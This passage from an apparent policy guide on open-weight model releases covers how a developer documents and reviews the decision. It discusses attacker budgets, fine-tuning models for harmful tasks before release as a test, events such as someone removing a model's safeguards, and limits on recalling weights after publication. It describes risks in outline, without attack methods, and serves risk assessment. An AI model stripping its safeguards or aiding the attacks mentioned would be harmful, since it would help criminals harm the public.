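8. **Losses that nobody could reverse**, including unlikely catastrophes.
9. **The result for each field**, at several dates, showing added harm and prevented harm as well as the difference.
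10. **Events that would reopen the decision**, and the person responsible for watching for them.

Zhang recommends writing down assumptions about attackers before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result can decide that the attacker in the test was unrealistic.

Whether an attacker can afford an attack can depend on whether somebody has shared a working setup. Zhang's categories of financial capacity include one from $1,000 to $50,000 and another from $50,000 to $1 million. An attacker with $20,000 could afford to repeat one of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks using a shared setup, but could not have paid for the project that produced the attacks. The memorandum should state whether it assumes that attackers have such a setup.

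Developers seldom publish the evidence for the fourth entry. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful tasks before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Thinking Machines has since done similar work for its Inkling models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores would not have shown.

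### Events that should reopen the decision

This table lists events that change one of the estimates enough to make the old result unreliable. The first four come from Commey and the fifth from Tse and colleagues. The last is included because vetted access reduces what defenders gain.

| Event | Main effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Another developer publishes comparable weights | Both sides gain less from this release |
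| The cost of running the model falls sharply | More opportunistic attackers, and more small defenders, can use it |
| Someone removes the safeguards | The safeguards deter fewer opportunistic attackers |
| Defenders fail to install promised protection | The deployed share falls |
| The developer changes the training, tools or kind of release | Earlier tests no longer describe the model |
| A provider of hosted models admits many more defenders | Defenders gain less from the release |

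Each event needs a number or a date, or people will argue later about whether it has happened. "The price of a complete attack run falls by half" is easier to apply than "costs fall". For promised repairs, the developer might state in the memorandum that it will reconsider if defenders have installed fewer than 60 per cent of the fixes by 1 June.

Small changes can also accumulate without any one of them triggering a review. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to check periodically whether a series of releases has changed what the threshold should be, even if each release looked acceptable at the time.

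Once the weights are public, a review can no longer delay or cancel the release, only change what the developer and others do next. This is a good reason to schedule a review shortly before publication, particularly if the developer completed its tests months earlier.

### What can still change after publication

A developer can delete the model's download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. This makes the model harder to find, but existing copies stay in use. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because they host so many. Removal may also achieve little. For example, the attack program ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub stopped hosting its code.

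The developer can publish a corrected version for users who want it, but attackers have no reason to switch. Tse and colleagues describe ways to trace an altered model back to the original, such as a watermark hidden in the weights. These might help investigators identify the model a criminal used, but a skilled user can defeat them.

Companies that rent out computing power have more influence, because many users cannot run the largest models on their own machines. To use a model as large as Kimi K3, a small criminal group would probably have to rent chips or use somebody else's copy. Hosting companies can check who their customers are and close accounts used for attacks. These measures become less effective as developers release smaller models that can do the same work.

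Governments can also act after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

The deployed share is probably the easiest part of the calculation to improve. In the one-year example, raising it from 40 to 80 per cent would cut the break-even figure from about 6 to 3. A developer can pay for engineers to help maintainers test and ship fixes, and a government can help small clinics install them. If the developer promised this help in its case for release, the memorandum should state who will pay for it and by when.
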